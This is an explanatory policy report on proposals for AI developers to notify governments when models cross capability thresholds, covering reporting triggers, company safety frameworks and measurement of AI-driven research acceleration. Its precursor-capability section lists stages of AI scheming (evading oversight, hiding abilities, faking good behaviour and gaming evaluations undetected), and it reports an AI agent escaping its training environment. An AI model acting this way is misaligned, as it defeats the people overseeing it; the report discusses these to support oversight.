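# Proposals for AI developers to notify and brief governments when models cross capability thresholds

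## Why governments would need to be told

The few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models are often called frontier developers; the best known are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These developers test new models for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone build a biological weapon, and some also test how much of AI research a model can do by itself. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer or a regulator holds that a model needs new safeguards or a new decision about whether to continue. Threshold notification is the idea that a developer should tell a government when a model has crossed, or is about to cross, such a threshold.

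Governments would need to be told because the company can run the model from its first day, while the government usually can't until later, if at all. Some proposals add a technical briefing, in which company staff explain to officials what the model can do, how sure they are, and what the implications are. By late 2026, developers had promised parts of this, a few laws required other parts, and officials in Washington had intervened after briefings on new models.

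### What the company knows

Test results are the most obvious information governments would need. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what outsiders would want to know about a model used inside a company, including its scores on tests of AI research skill, any sharp improvement over public models in a field such as hacking, how long it runs without human steering, and the share of changes to the company's training process that human experts review. Developers publish some of this when they release a model, but they mostly choose what to say about unreleased models and when to say it.

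Internal deployment means a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before a public release and sometimes without one. Many writers restrict the term to models that only the developer can use. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does privileged work, such as writing training code or generating training data, even if the public can use it too. Their definition seems better for this purpose, since a developer can use a model already on sale to build its successor.

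At a closed workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in July 2025, company researchers confirmed that they often start using new models before the public does (Toner, Beers and colleagues, *When AI Builds AI*, 2026). One said he had used internal tools to make about a thousand new practice environments for training later models, far more than he could have built alone. Outsiders can see very little of this. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts AI companies with nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a long study of internal deployment, acknowledges a significant information gap about how companies organise it.

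Outsiders have the most trouble seeing how much AI speeds up a company's own research. AI research automation is the use of AI to do some or all of the work of developing AI. Outsiders can test a released model on coding problems, but those tests don't show how much faster the next model is being developed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes this point and gives some internal figures. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent guessed that the newest model let them produce about four times as much as they would with no AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat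 lower.

Such numbers are hard to interpret from outside. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's own tests showed progress speeding up with its recent Mythos models, while independent benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. To settle the matter, an official would need data that only the companies hold. Anthropic has promised to publish more about how AI has sped up its work, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), but the promise is voluntary and covers only one company.

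The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. Anthropic reserves the term for the end point, a system that designs and develops its successor without human help, and said in the same piece that it had not yet reached that point. Participants in Toner and colleagues' workshop disagreed widely about how likely a runaway version is. They broadly agreed that it is possible, and that a very large acceleration could happen in secret inside companies, with few outward signs until the resulting systems were used in the outside world.

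### Why months matter

Lead time is the period between when a government learns of a model's capability and when that capability can do harm or can no longer be contained. Governments can tolerate a slow warning if the lead time is long, but many current proposals assume it will be short.

The proposals centre on what can be called a safety window, a period of months near the point where AI could transform the economy or its own development, when developers and governments would work to reduce risk before going further. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development. That autumn, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected a halt to AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but called for slowing down at what he considers the most dangerous stretch. He proposes,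 among other things, that a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for internal AI research. Anthropic has committed to 14 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow.

Quarterly reporting can take longer than those waits. Under California's law on frontier AI, developers submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. If a model crosses a threshold early in a quarter and the developer reports it only in that summary, officials may read about it some 90 days later. By then, a 60-day window would have been closed for a month and a 14-day window for more than two months.

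Models also become more capable during the delay. Anthropic estimates that the length of software tasks they can reliably complete doubles about every four months, while Fist and colleagues use an estimate of roughly seven. Over 90 days, that length would grow by a factor of about 1.7 at the faster rate and 1.3 at the slower, so a three-month-old report may describe a model that its developer has already surpassed.

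The window may also be less useful than its advocates hope. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran Amodei's proposal through a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In that forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. This is one model of a process nobody has observed, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But if the delay is close to four months, a government that takes three months to find out what has happened would lose most of the benefit.

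### Incidents, tests and licences

Threshold notification is different from incident reporting, though people often confuse them. An incident is an event, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a developer losing control of a system, or someone getting hurt. A threshold notification reports that a model can now do something it could not do before, even if nothing has gone wrong. Legislators do not always distinguish the two. According to Fist and colleagues, the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would require a report on an internal model that has shown, unprompted, that it can materially accelerate AI research, which amounts to a threshold notification.

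In pre-release testing, government experts run their own tests on the model, as the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does. This gives them better evidence than a notification, which contains the developer's findings and which officials must at first take on trust. But tests scheduled around release dates miss whatever a model does inside the company in the months before, and they miss entirely any model that the company never releases.

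Under a licensing regime, a company may not proceed until the government agrees, whereas notification alone lets it carry on after telling the government, unless someone with the legal power to stop it intervenes. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) recommends that governments consider better reporting immediately, but says licences are justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. On this view, reporting comes first and helps to show whether stricter regulation is needed. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei gave a similar reason for Anthropic's earlier support of transparency laws, arguing that detailed rules written too soon would probably have missed the risks that mattered most.

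### Where the idea came from

The modern case for notifying governments usually starts with *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper whose contributors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks. The paper bases its case on three problems. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in wide use, and abilities spread quickly through theft, imitation or open release. If a government first learns of a dangerous ability when the product launches, it is too late to do much about any of these problems.

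So regulators need what the paper calls visibility, which it says they could get through voluntary disclosure, mandatory reporting, audits, and protection for whistleblowers. Anderljung and colleagues warned that a government's files on frontier models would be worth stealing, and advised officials to collect only what they clearly needed and show it to few people. They acknowledged that their definition of a frontier model was too loose to write into law. They asked for visibility in general rather than notice when a model reaches a set level of ability, and gave serious accidents as an example of what companies might have to report.

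A federal reporting rule followed within months, in the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) of Artificial Intelligence, better known as Executive Order 14110. President Joe Biden signed it on 30 October 2023. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government make demands of private industry for the sake of national defence. Companies had to describe:

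- any training of powerful models that was under way or planned, and how they were protecting it;
- who held the model weights, and how they were guarding them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Until official guidance existed, these had to include any tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

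The order defined the models it covered by ability, such as whether they could substantially help a non-expert make a weapon. Ability is hard to measure before a model exists, so the interim trigger was the amount of computation used in training, set at more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report. Running at its peak, a cluster of that size would take 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the 10²⁶ threshold. Real training runs take longer because they fall well short of peak speed.

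Computing power is a crude guide to what a model can do, but a company knows the figure before training begins. Because the order covered planned training, officials could in principle learn of a model before it existed, which is earlier than any notification based on a capability threshold could arrive. However, the reporting rule did not require developers to report how much AI was speeding up their own research.

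The rule lasted about a year. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) covered its start in late January 2024. That September the government proposed a regulation to make the reporting permanent but, as Fist and colleagues note, never finalised it. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order had left out how firms use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an October 2026 framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would require firms to disclose this.

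### The argument in six premises

Put as a chain, the case for threshold notification runs as follows, with the most serious doubt about each step beside it.

1. Developers learn of a new ability first. Anderljung and colleagues themselves point out that users have repeatedly drawn abilities out of released models that went beyond what the developers expected.
2. Someone can recognise a crossing when it happens. With AI research automation, Toner and colleagues warn, data on the most telling tasks may not appear until shortly before full automation.
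3. The developer will report it. A report can expose trade secrets and attract regulators, so the company with the most to tell may have the most reason to wait.
4. The report reaches people who understand it, in time. Fist and colleagues conclude that the US government lacks the institutions to keep up fully with the technical developments that would matter.
5. Those people can do something useful. In some fields, and biology looks like the worst of them, defences may take longer to build than any warning allows.
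6. What they do is better than what would have happened without the warning. Alarmed officials may reach for something blunt, such as a ban on new data centres, that does a lot of damage and little good.

If each of the six premises had a 90% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the chance of all six holding would be about 53%; at 80% each, it would be 26%. Nobody has measured these chances, and they can change. The fourth and fifth premises depend heavily on staff, expertise and legal powers that a government can acquire if it starts early enough. Winter and Bullock build their case on this in *Radical Optionality*, arguing that such capacity takes a long time to build, that gathering information places very little burden on developers, and that a government that waits until the dangers are unmistakable will probably act too late.

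A notice that takes little effort could be justified by even a fairly low chance of success, provided that failure would be harmless. But a warning that provokes a bad policy leaves everyone worse off than no warning would have. A missing warning can also do harm, because officials who expect to hear from a company may take its silence to mean that no model has crossed a threshold, when the company may have failed to recognise that one had.

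## What counts as crossing a capability threshold

A developer can report a threshold crossing only if somebody recognises it, so a notification rule must define what triggers a report. Proposals use four main kinds of trigger: training compute (the amount of computation used to train a model); a measured capability (a test result, such as a score for hacking skill); a precursor capability (a weaker ability that tends to appear before a dangerous one); and an observed incident, such as a theft of model weights.

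| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How early it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large training runs, including planned ones | Strong models that needed less compute, and gains made after training | Before training starts |
| Precursor capability | Steps towards a danger that somebody has mapped | Dangers that arrive by another route | Before the dangerous ability, by an unknown margin |
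| Measured capability | Abilities the developer tests for | Abilities that nobody tested or that testers failed to draw out | When the results come in |
| Observed incident | Failures that somebody notices | Dangerous abilities that nobody has used yet | During or after the event |

### Compute, tests and incidents

Compute is the easiest of these to check, and a company can't lower the figure by not testing its model. But ability no longer follows compute closely. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the older GPT-4.5, while methods for teaching models to reason, applied late in training, were improving fast. Epoch expected this to be temporary, but in December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, some far fewer, and that these included models that advanced the frontier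 (reported by the Chinese outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). President Biden's 2023 order set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, so the same rule would have missed most Claude models released in 2026.

Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers in several countries were relying on the link between pretraining scale and capability just as companies were turning to other methods. Legislators could lower the compute threshold, but a lower one would also cover more models that pose little danger, and it would need lowering again as methods improved.

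Capability tests measure dangerous capabilities directly. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a trial in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates is the model's contribution. This is much better evidence than a compute figure, but it takes time to collect and applies only to the version of the model that the novices used and the help they had in using it.

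Incidents are usually easier to agree on. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, escaped its closed training environment (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). This was clearly important, without any need to interpret a benchmark. But an incident alerts officials only once something has already gone wrong. Near misses would alert them earlier, but the Frontier Model Forum (2026) argues in a May brief that voluntary channels generally suit near misses and other minor warning signs better than formal reporting does. Voluntary reporting would spare officials many trivial reports, but it would also let developers decide whether to share the most useful early evidence.

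### The zoning scheme for precursor capabilities

Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, tried to define precursor capabilities well enough for developers to report them. They work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. They objected that under existing arrangements companies shared too little, too vaguely and too late. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4o on 14 May 2024 and published its account of the model's risks on 8 August, 86 days later.

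Their method starts from a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards, and works backwards. At each stage, the analyst asks what a model must already be able to do. A skill counts as a precursor only if the later ability would be impossible without it. They compare this to a thief robbing a vault, who needs locksmithing, which requires skill with tools, which requires hand-eye coordination, and who must at least be able to see or feel the vault. The analyst then sorts the skills into zones by how close they are to the red line. Developers would tell a government AI institute about each skill when their own tests first find it, and the institute would guard information about skills in zones closer to the line more tightly.

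Their worked example is scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Slightly condensed, the zones run as follows:

1. The model can reason about itself, about the existence of oversight, and about how it and others affect each other.
2. It can achieve goals, and can reason that its goals differ from those of the people overseeing it and that it could pursue them covertly.
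3. It can work out that discovery would make success less likely, and that it would need to evade or weaken oversight.
4. It can pursue goals covertly, hide its abilities, and fake good behaviour in tests.
5. It can do these things under strong oversight.
6. It can game evaluations without anyone noticing.

The zones are ordered by which capabilities depend on others. For example, a model can't reason about undermining other people's oversight unless it can reason that other people can affect it. If developers reported only at the red line, officials wouldn't hear about a model until it reached the sixth zone.

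However, a skill that a dangerous ability requires can be very weak evidence of that ability. Let D be the dangerous ability and S the required skill. Every model with D has S, so Bayes' rule reduces to P(D | S) = P(D) / P(S). Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of next year's models will be able to scheme. If 90% of models can reason about themselves, finding that skill in a new model raises the probability that it can scheme only from 5% to 5.6%. If 10% of models can hide their abilities in tests, finding that skill raises the probability to 50%. The early zones give plenty of lead time but hardly any information about whether a model is dangerous, so an office that received a notice for each of them would soon have good reason to ignore the notices.

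From the fourth zone on, a model can hide its capabilities, so the developer's tests become less trustworthy when a notice would be most useful. For scheming, at least, this suggests placing the duty to report around the second and third zones, where the skills are specific enough to be informative and the tests still work.

This approach also requires agreement on the zones. Pistillo and Stix offer theirs as an illustration rather than a finished list, and the companies' own lists at the time did not match. For the risk of a model acting autonomously, Anthropic's precursors included deceiving humans and exploiting software vulnerabilities, OpenAI's included self-improvement and an understanding of programming, and Google DeepMind named only acquiring resources and sustaining copies of itself. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) suggests that the Frontier Model Forum broker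 an initial consensus and that standards bodies follow.

### Two thresholds for automated AI research

The best-known attempt to set thresholds for AI research automation is *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. The paper defines two thresholds.

A company reaches Threshold One when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. The test is whether the company would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents in its software research than by laying off half of its engineers and researchers. By then, the paper says, its staff should thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its models and why it believes them safe, without relying on the models to judge the evidence. The company should also have tools that detect agents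 misusing computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs.

Threshold Two is the point at which AI agents can rapidly improve to catastrophic capabilities. Each part of the definition has a rough number attached:

- the improvement takes about a year or less;
- the resulting systems could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people;
- it takes less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training;
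- it needs no more human help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give.

By this point, developers should quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that AI-accelerated research creates or increases, including risks they see in models used only internally. Their security should be good enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing the software and to prevent an AI system from copying itself to outside computers.

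So the duty to inform a government begins at Threshold Two. A company could cross Threshold One by handing most of its research to AI agents and not have to report it to anyone. But Clymer and colleagues suggest that governments might start monitoring earlier, by running continuous evaluations on internal models or interviewing technical staff.

The paper calls the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and they would be hard to use as triggers. Threshold One rests on an experiment that no company will run. The paper proposes no metric for Threshold Two, because a developer that saw its models improving could not be confident that the trend would last, and it acknowledges that models might never cross this threshold. The thresholds make more sense as deadlines for having safety practices ready. The paper estimates that most of the practices it wants take over two years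 to prepare, so a company that started only when it noticed a crossing would have most of them in place over two years late.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, began a trial in August 2025 to measure the speed-up by comparing programmers given AI tools with programmers from whom they were withheld, but concluded that the trial gave an unreliable signal. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those developers probably benefit most from the tools, so losing them lowers the estimate. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up.

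Indirect measures of research speed depend on assumptions. Anthropic's figure of eight times as much code per engineer covers only coding, which is one part of research. In a July 2026 note, METR converted this figure into a research speed-up using a standard economic formula, M^β, where M is the growth in code output and β is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the speed-up is 2.83. If coding had taken a third of their time, it would be 2. Both results assume that a line of AI-written code is as good and as concise as a line from before 2025.

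Even then, AI progress does not speed up as much as researchers do. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineering is 1.6 times faster but overall AI progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster, since progress also depends on computing power for experiments and on larger training runs. Anthropic's staff guessed at a fourfold productivity gain in a poll, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks exactly what the question was and how long people spent answering it.

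Another approach is to measure how fast the models improve, regardless of how the work gets done. METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They used the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

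*Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) reported that Anthropic had said in August that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. That may be compatible with METR's estimate, which compared Anthropic's pace with Anthropic's own past pace. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7.

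METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold, even though METR's staff had months of access and are some of the best-informed outsiders. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further. In her reading, Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

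### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI has proposed a measure that would avoid most of these judgements. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in November 2026 that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. If a model assigns probability pᵢ to each piece of text that actually comes next, its average loss over N pieces is L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, and its perplexity is e^L. For example, a model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, backed perplexity as a shared measure for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

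An advantage of perplexity is that a developer can measure it at the end of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, before the model has learned to act as an agent. It also reflects efficiency gains that a compute figure misses, as a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit by itself. His main objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from attempts at tasks such as writing code. The figures from his post, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), support this. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the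 same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a much better loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored lower, 137 against 149. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3.

Kaplan adds that companies could change the measured loss by changing how they train or test, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make models more capable. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare trends in loss between companies but not the loss values themselves.

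The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests. By Kaplan's account, Pachocki wanted limits based on loss "and other measurements", and Kaplan also wants to combine several measures, including how much AI is accelerating AI research. A set of measures that covered the danger properly would have to include this acceleration, which METR, even with eleven weeks inside the company, could only place between 1.1 and 2.9.

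### Gradual gains, hidden abilities and unreleased models

When an ability rises steadily, no single test result stands out, and analysts tend to find the turning point long afterwards. Epoch AI dated a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, but did so at least 19 months later, in an analysis that includes a model from November 2025. Data from METR's benchmark, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete, show a similar acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

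When a capability rises gradually, the standard of proof matters as much as the threshold. METR's estimate of the speed-up, for example, is 1.9 times, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under a rule requiring notice of a twofold speed-up, the developer would have to report now if the speed-up only had to be plausible. If the evidence had to rule out anything lower, the developer would not have to report yet, and might not for many months. The lower standard will produce false alarms, but a notice takes little effort, and waiting for certainty would use up most of the lead time.

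A harder case is a model that tests below a threshold but later proves more capable because someone wrote better prompts, connected it to better tools or let it work for longer. The developer had nothing to report when it tested the model, and there may be no new version to trigger another test. In its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, OpenAI asks for clear rules on when later versions of a model need re-evaluation, but such rules would not help when the model itself hasn't changed. A rule could instead require new tests at fixed intervals, or whenever a developer finds a method that markedly raises performance. The developer will often find such methods first, since it can use far more computing power to run its own models than outside users can.

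A company may also have models that it never releases. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses one that Anthropic called Model 2. On a test of how far a model could substitute for the company's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic disclosed this voluntarily in an August 2026 report that described the situation as of 15 July. Kaplan's charts later showed three more unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above anything Anthropic was selling.

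Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up with Mythos and no other change in pace, while internal models show a sustained acceleration. A trigger tied to release would miss all of these internal models. An incident rule might miss them too. Under OpenAI's blueprint, companies would report critical safety incidents involving "deployed models", and whether that includes models used only internally would depend on the definition. Pistillo and Stix propose tying the duty to the developer's first positive test result, which would cover internal models provided that the developer runs the test.

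### The incentive not to test

A serious objection to basing a duty to report on test results is that it gives developers a reason not to run the tests, since a report may lead to delays or bring in regulators. A company that searched hard for dangerous abilities would have the most to report, while a careless competitor could truthfully say it had found nothing. If developers skipped tests, everyone would also lose what the tests would have shown about how to make the models safer.

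The incentive is probably stronger for some abilities than for others. A company gains little commercially from learning that its model can help make a pathogen, but it gains a great deal from knowing how much its models speed up its own research, because it plans its hiring and computing budget around that. So developers will probably keep measuring AI research automation regardless of the law, though they may do it informally and avoid recording a conclusion.

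One reply is to make testing compulsory. OpenAI's blueprint would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate the most capable models before release once it has the expertise. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be weakest when CAISI was busiest and most likely to miss deadlines. Where developers run the required tests themselves, it is much easier to require a test than to require a real effort to find the capability. A legislator could go further and presume that an untested model has crossed the threshold, so that the developer would gain nothing by not testing.

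Another reply is to bring in outside assessors. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can reach conclusions the developer did not. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. Doing the same every quarter at five developers would need roughly a dozen people, so labour is not the obstacle. But METR was there at Anthropic's invitation, and Anthropic could redact its findings. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to its own risk staff's.

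Khan doubts that a market of private assessors is the right model. Few qualified firms exist, and a company that hires and pays its own auditor compromises the auditor's independence. Khan argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government staff could do the assessments themselves, perhaps sooner and with less risk of industry influence. That seems right for the next few years, as long as the government can hire the staff.

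### Terms without agreed measurements

Khan's most basic criticism of the blueprint is that its key terms have no agreed measurements, which both compulsory tests and outside assessors need. No accepted method exists for measuring recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and evaluators have not agreed on methods even for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. The blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its provisions on testing, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. To show how hard it could be to define "critical safety incident", Khan cites a law Congress passed in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, officials still had no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

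Under the blueprint, CAISI would develop the missing methods with the companies it measures. Khan accepts that some industry input is unavoidable because the companies have most of the expertise, but wants published methods, independent validation and a public body with the final say. Otherwise, the companies would in effect decide what counts as dangerous.

This is a stronger argument against penalties and bans than against notification. A company that faces a fine needs to know exactly where the threshold is. Officials who only want to know what is happening can ask for the underlying numbers on a fixed schedule, before anyone declares that a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic has proposed publishing three such measures: how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. With regular figures like these, officials would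 have seen the acceleration of 2026 while METR and Anthropic were still disagreeing about the threshold, though they would have had to interpret the figures themselves.

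## What developers have promised and proposed

Since 2023, developers have promised in joint pledges and in their own safety frameworks to keep governments informed. A safety framework sets out a company's capability thresholds and how the company will respond when a model crosses one. Most of the promises are vague about when a company would report and to whom. One of the clearest, from Anthropic, was in force in 2025 but no longer was by July 2026.

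### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed to work toward telling the US government about "advances in frontier capabilities" and new dangers, according to text quoted in a 2025 post on the AI Futures blog. Crossing a capability threshold would count as such an advance. But the text specifies no threshold or date, and because the companies agreed only to work toward telling the government, they could delay for years without breaking the commitment.

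Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks and, "as appropriate", to give trusted bodies, including their home governments, information too sensitive to publish. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve published frameworks in December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty companies still had none after a year and a half. The promise to share sensitive information is much harder for outsiders to check, because each company decides what is appropriate and any sharing happens in private.

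METR sorted the contents of the twelve frameworks into nine common elements, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting development. Notifying a government is not one of the nine, though Anthropic's framework included it at the time.

Even a firm promise to report crossings would cover only the dangers for which a company has set thresholds. Google DeepMind's and Microsoft's frameworks covered AI research, but Meta's covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. A promise by Meta to report every crossing would therefore not have required it to report that AI had taken over its research. xAI's framework covered malicious use and loss of control, and described thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

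### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise now

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's own thresholds, which it was still applying in September 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The table compares these documents' main disclosure clauses with the one that Anthropic dropped.

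| Document | Promise | Trigger | Who is told | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | "notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" | A model needs stronger protections than the ASL-2 standard | A US body that Anthropic considers relevant | None |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | "share this content with policymakers", meaning the worst threat pathways and advice on detecting them | A model can replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons | Policymakers, unspecified | None |
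| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Publish an analysis of the model's risks | Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any it has analysed publicly | The public | 30 days |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | "release information about our Preparedness Framework results" | A major deployment | The public | None |
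| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Report to "appropriate authorities" | OpenAI determines that the law requires it to report an incident | The authorities concerned | As the law requires |

Anthropic grades its safeguards by AI Safety Level (ASL). In 2025, ASL-2 was its default standard, and ASL-3 was a stricter one for models that might, for example, help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. So the 2025 clause was a form of threshold notification, and in some ways a good one. Anthropic treated a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it, so doubt was enough to trigger a notice. Anthropic added in a footnote that, for models it did not release to the public, it would "likely" share evaluation details with a US government body instead of publishing a summary.

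But the clause set no deadline, did not specify what a notice should contain, and did not require Anthropic to disclose that it had given one. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 protections while the clause was in force, so it should have notified somebody, but the policy gave outsiders no way to check whether it had.

Version 3.4 no longer contains the clause. The policy's change log does not mention its removal, though the entry for the complete rewrite of February 2026 only refers readers to a separate summary. There are decent reasons to drop the clause. Once every leading model needs ASL-3 protections, officials learn little from hearing that another does. Anthropic also now handles its legal duties in separate documents, and every three to six months it publishes Risk Reports that explain why it considers its models safe enough to use. Officials in any country can read these reports.

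For internal models, these publications are a weaker substitute for notifying governments. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a model for internal research, but if it took the full 30 days to publish, a model it judged riskier on the day training ended could have been doing AI research for 16 days before officials read about it. Anthropic can also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the public version of a Risk Report. Under the old footnote, officials could have seen evaluation details that the public could not.

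Anthropic has also raised its threshold for automated AI research. Under version 2.2 of its policy, a model crossed the lower of two research thresholds if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but acknowledged that ruling it out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. The rewritten policy took effect two weeks later. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

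The July revision narrowed the second test. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if overall AI progress held steady, even if it estimated that progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. It reasons that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that a steady pace might simply continue. This definition is defensible, but a notice based on it would reach officials later than one based on the entry-level test. Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

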